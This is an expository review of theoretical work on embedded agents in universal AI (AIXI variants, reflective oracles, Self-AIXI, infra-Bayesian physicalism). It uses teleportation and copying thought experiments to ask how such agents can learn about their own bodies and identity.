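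They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern of cells, which they call the agent's heart, survives, and 0 afterwards. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may have to learn about gliders to avoid them. This agent can die, and a good one will act to protect its heart, although its program need not contain any description of the heart or the utility function.

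Suppose a teleporter erases the heart and rebuilds it a hundred cells away at the next step. The move doesn't reduce utility if $u$ checks for the pattern anywhere on the grid, but utility is zero from then on if $u$ checks only the original cells. A third designer might require the heart to move one cell at a time, since $u$ depends on the whole history and can count a sudden jump as death. The agent that arrives has the same program in all three cases, so it would give the same answer if someone asked whether it had survived. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" and what it means for an agent to live or die among the questions their framework allows people to discuss, but they do not answer them.

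Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of being inside the world but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The formula defines the best program, but we can't tell from it whether that program would plan, make predictions or have beliefs about itself. Which program is best depends on $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit they have little insight into the $\rho$ of our own universe.

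### Predicting actions along with percepts

Wyeth and Hutter prefer to change AIXI as little as possible. They began this work because Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. AIXI's mixture predicts percepts and takes the actions as given. Their *joint AIXI* applies the same kind of mixture to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, so one program can generate both what the robot does and what it sees. Such a program might simulate the processor in the box and use the same physics to produce both the robot's commands and its arm movements.

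The agent's own behaviour then becomes evidence. If program $\nu_i$ starts with weight $w_i$, its weight after history $h$ and action $a$ is proportional to $w_i\,\nu_i(ha)$, where $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability it assigned to the history and action together. Each action therefore shifts weight toward the programs that assigned it a higher probability given $h$.

But no program in the mixture computes joint AIXI's choices, so the mixture always lacks a true hypothesis about the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that digit as its reward.

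Ordinary AIXI is guaranteed to learn this. If the copying environment has a prior weight of $2^{-10}$, the product of the probabilities AIXI gives to the rewards it receives never falls below $2^{-10}$. It can therefore give the correct reward a probability of one half or less on at most ten occasions. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, all of them uncomputable, the product tends to zero and the agent never settles on the rule.

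A small correction called *normalisation* solves this. Suppose the mixture, which is a semimeasure, assigns probability 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.0001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.3999 unassigned. Normalisation divides both figures by their sum, which raises the first to 0.9998. With this correction, joint AIXI's predictions converge to certainty in every deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts, whoever picks the actions. The uncorrected agent's error in the copying environment is therefore that it keeps leaving some probability for no percept at all, not that it comes to expect the wrong reward. If that unassigned probability is a chance of death, as Martin and colleagues suggested, uncorrected joint AIXI would go on suspecting that it was about to die.

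Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. Nobody knows how joint AIXI behaves when it picks its own actions either, because it may never produce any of the sequences an adversary would use.

If a teleporter is deterministic, always delivering the robot and giving the same reward, a normalised joint AIXI that kept using it would come to predict the reward with near certainty. It could also assign some probability to the hypothesis that a processor in the second room now produces its actions. But a single program generates the record from both sides of the trip, and that program doesn't have to specify whether the same robot was on both sides or a different one was on each.

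### Letting the agent into its own mixture

Wyeth and Hutter had to assume an adversary because joint AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. Including it creates a problem because an agent that could look up a prediction of its next action might do the opposite.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got round this with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine $T$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where $T$ may also consult the oracle. Suppose a machine asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. If it answers yes half the time, the machine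 outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so there is no contradiction.

If all of AIXI's hypotheses have access to such an oracle, they include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. Leike and two colleagues later showed that a computer could approximate one of these oracles ever more closely. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, an excellent approach to embeddedness. It still assumes unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation.

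Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), gave AIXI a model of its own behaviour. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, which it updates on percepts, and a mixture $\zeta$ over policies that it might be running, which it updates on its own actions. It chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and behaving afterwards as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI therefore looks for the best action only one step ahead. But each choice enters its record, so $\zeta$ learns to expect further improvements of the same kind, and over time the agent can come to act as though it had planned much further.

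Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's if two conditions hold. The first is that $\zeta$ includes the policy that Self-AIXI runs. Reflective oracles make this possible, and Wyeth's post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth* describes the application as suggesting an embedded version of AIXI. The second condition is roughly that an untried action doesn't lead the agent into situations where its self-model is a much worse guide. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this usually holds, but Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion. His own attempt at a replacement has a gap in its proof, which he has marked as broken.

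Self-AIXI can find out which policy it is running, but a policy is only a rule that gives an action for every history, and it includes nothing about a body. Cut-and-paste teleportation preserves both the rule and the history, so Self-AIXI would identify the same policy before and after. A robot from another factory with the same program and memory would also identify that policy.

Wyeth's own proposal combines a reflective oracle with joint prediction of actions and percepts. His agent can learn that radiation corrupts its actions, and so predict that it will misbehave in a contaminated room. Unlike hardened AIXI, it can do this without recomputing its past choices.

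### Learning from one's own behaviour

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the joint approach furthest. Each hypothesis is a *universe* $\lambda$, which gives probabilities for the agent's next action and next percept. After acting and observing, the agent updates its beliefs on both the action and the percept. If the true universe, which includes the agent, is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities along its actual history.

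Meulemans and colleagues construct a new kind of oracle to ensure that the true universe is included. It answers questions about the predictions of a mixture of programs that can consult the same oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it never assigns an arbitrary output to a program that gets stuck. But all agents that use it must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

The most important difference from Self-AIXI is that an agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings can depend on each other. A robot that discovers how it behaves also learns something about any other robot that may run the same program. Suppose this robot and another must each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 5. Armstrong's copies knew that they were copies, but this robot initially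 thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other is its copy. If the other isn't a copy, the robot expects it to choose by coin toss.

Now suppose the two robots' choices matched in ten earlier trials of another task. A double was certain to match each time and a coin-tosser had an even chance, so the odds that the other robot is a double rise by a factor of 1,024, and the probability becomes about 51%. Cooperating is then worth about 2.26 and refusing about 1.99, so the robot cooperates, as it would at any probability above 43%.

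Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a preference for simple universes always produces some dependence of this kind. If a robot's program takes 1,000 bits to write down, describing a universe with two unrelated robots may take 1,000 bits more than describing one with two copies of the same robot, because the same bits can be reused for the second copy.

An agent can lose reward by treating its own actions as evidence. *Universal AI as Imitation* described this practice as a mistake for an agent trying to find its arm. Suppose a robot has just been switched on and doesn't know which of two equally likely factories built it. Robots from the good factory stay on their pads 99% of the time, and robots from the bad factory leave 99% of the time. A robot that stays earns 0.6 if it came from the good factory and 0.1 if it came from the bad one. Leaving adds 0.1 in either case, so an agent that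 considers only what its actions cause would leave. But an agent that counts leaving as a sign of where it was built expects 0.595 if it stays and 0.205 if it leaves, so it stays and misses the extra 0.1.

This robot's first reward would tell it which factory it came from. But an agent may never test some of its other beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some starting beliefs will make the agent follow that policy, because it would treat any departure from the policy as strong evidence that it is in a low-reward universe. This is a version of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest that the problem may be worse for agents embedded in their world.

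Their agent can predict more than Self-AIXI about what happens after a teleportation. It can consider a universe in which physics runs the agent's program first in one body and then in the other, predict how it will act on arrival, and expect any double to act the same way. But each universe still produces a single record, from one agent's point of view. After copy-then-delete teleportation, the surviving robot has a record in which every trip ended well, so it would presumably become as confident as AIXI that the next trip will too.

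### Which computations does the world run?

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, starts from the agent's program instead of its record. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, introduces the theory, which she developed with Alex Appel to solve the problem that Bensinger had described. A hypothesis in this theory covers both the physical world and the computations that this world runs. The agent doesn't have to find the source of a special channel of data. It asks in which worlds its own program would be running with its present memory. ("Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses sets of probability distributions, instead of a single one, and plans for the worst of them.)

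What the agent values also depends on which computations run and what they output. Cut-and-paste teleportation therefore makes no difference to the agent, since the same program continues with the same memory. "The program was moved" and "the program was erased and an identical one started" are the same hypothesis unless the physics differs. The theory represents only whether a computation runs, not how many places it runs in. Two robots with identical memories therefore count as one until their percepts differ, so until then a designer doesn't have to choose between adding and averaging their rewards.

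This settles the traveller's question by definition, and someone who thinks his body matters will reject the definition. People may also find it hard to accept that, in the theory's original form, an agent can want a computation to run but can never want one not to run, so a robot could not prefer that its copy in the red room never wake.

Wyeth finds the wider infra-Bayesian programme more promising the more he studies it, because its researchers look for algorithms with provable guarantees. But he suspects they will struggle to show that their theory describes any agents except those they build themselves.

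### Why "moved" and "replaced" still tie

For an agent that learns only from percepts, two hypotheses that give every percept the same probability keep their odds for ever. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues also learn from their actions, so the odds between two universes are

$$\frac{w(\lambda_1\mid h)}{w(\lambda_2\mid h)}=\frac{w(\lambda_1)}{w(\lambda_2)}\times\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\lambda_1(a_k\mid h_{k-1})}{\lambda_2(a_k\mid h_{k-1})}\times\frac{\lambda_1(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)}{\lambda_2(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)}$$

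The fraction for actions always cancels for AIXI, but it may not for an embedded agent. When it doesn't, the agent can learn some facts about its hardware that AIXI would miss.

Suppose a robot runs on either an old processor or a new one, and would get the same pictures and rewards from both. The old processor jams on one step in ten and sends "wait" instead of the robot's chosen command. The new one does so on one step in a thousand, and the robot never chooses "wait" itself. After twenty steps, the robot's record of sent commands contains two waits. Each wait is 100 times as probable on the old processor, and each of the other eighteen commands is about 0.9 times as probable, so the odds in favour of the old processor rise by a factor of about 1,500. The robot now has good evidence that it runs on the old processor, although none of that evidence came from its percepts. A copy with a slight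 fault could discover in the same way that it was the copy, even in a room identical to the original's.

However, observation cannot tell a robot which of two perfect copies it is while they run in step. Two universes might contain the same two boxes, with one returning the record of the box on the left and the other returning the record of the box on the right. Each action and percept has the same probability in both universes. A robot can now state "I am the computation in the box on the left", which AIXI could not, but the odds of that statement depend only on the lengths of the two programs, as they did with Hutter's observer localisation. If engineers touch one of the boxes with a probe, the records diverge and each robot can find out which box holds its computation.

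No probe can do this for "moved" and "replaced". The robot that arrives has the same program and memory under both, so both fractions equal 1 at every step. Giving it a microscope or a sense of its own memory use only adds percepts that both hypotheses predict equally well.

The convergence theorem does not remove the limits either. Meulemans and colleagues say that the agent's predictions eventually become indistinguishable from those of the true universe, but two universes that give every record the same probability meet that standard equally well.
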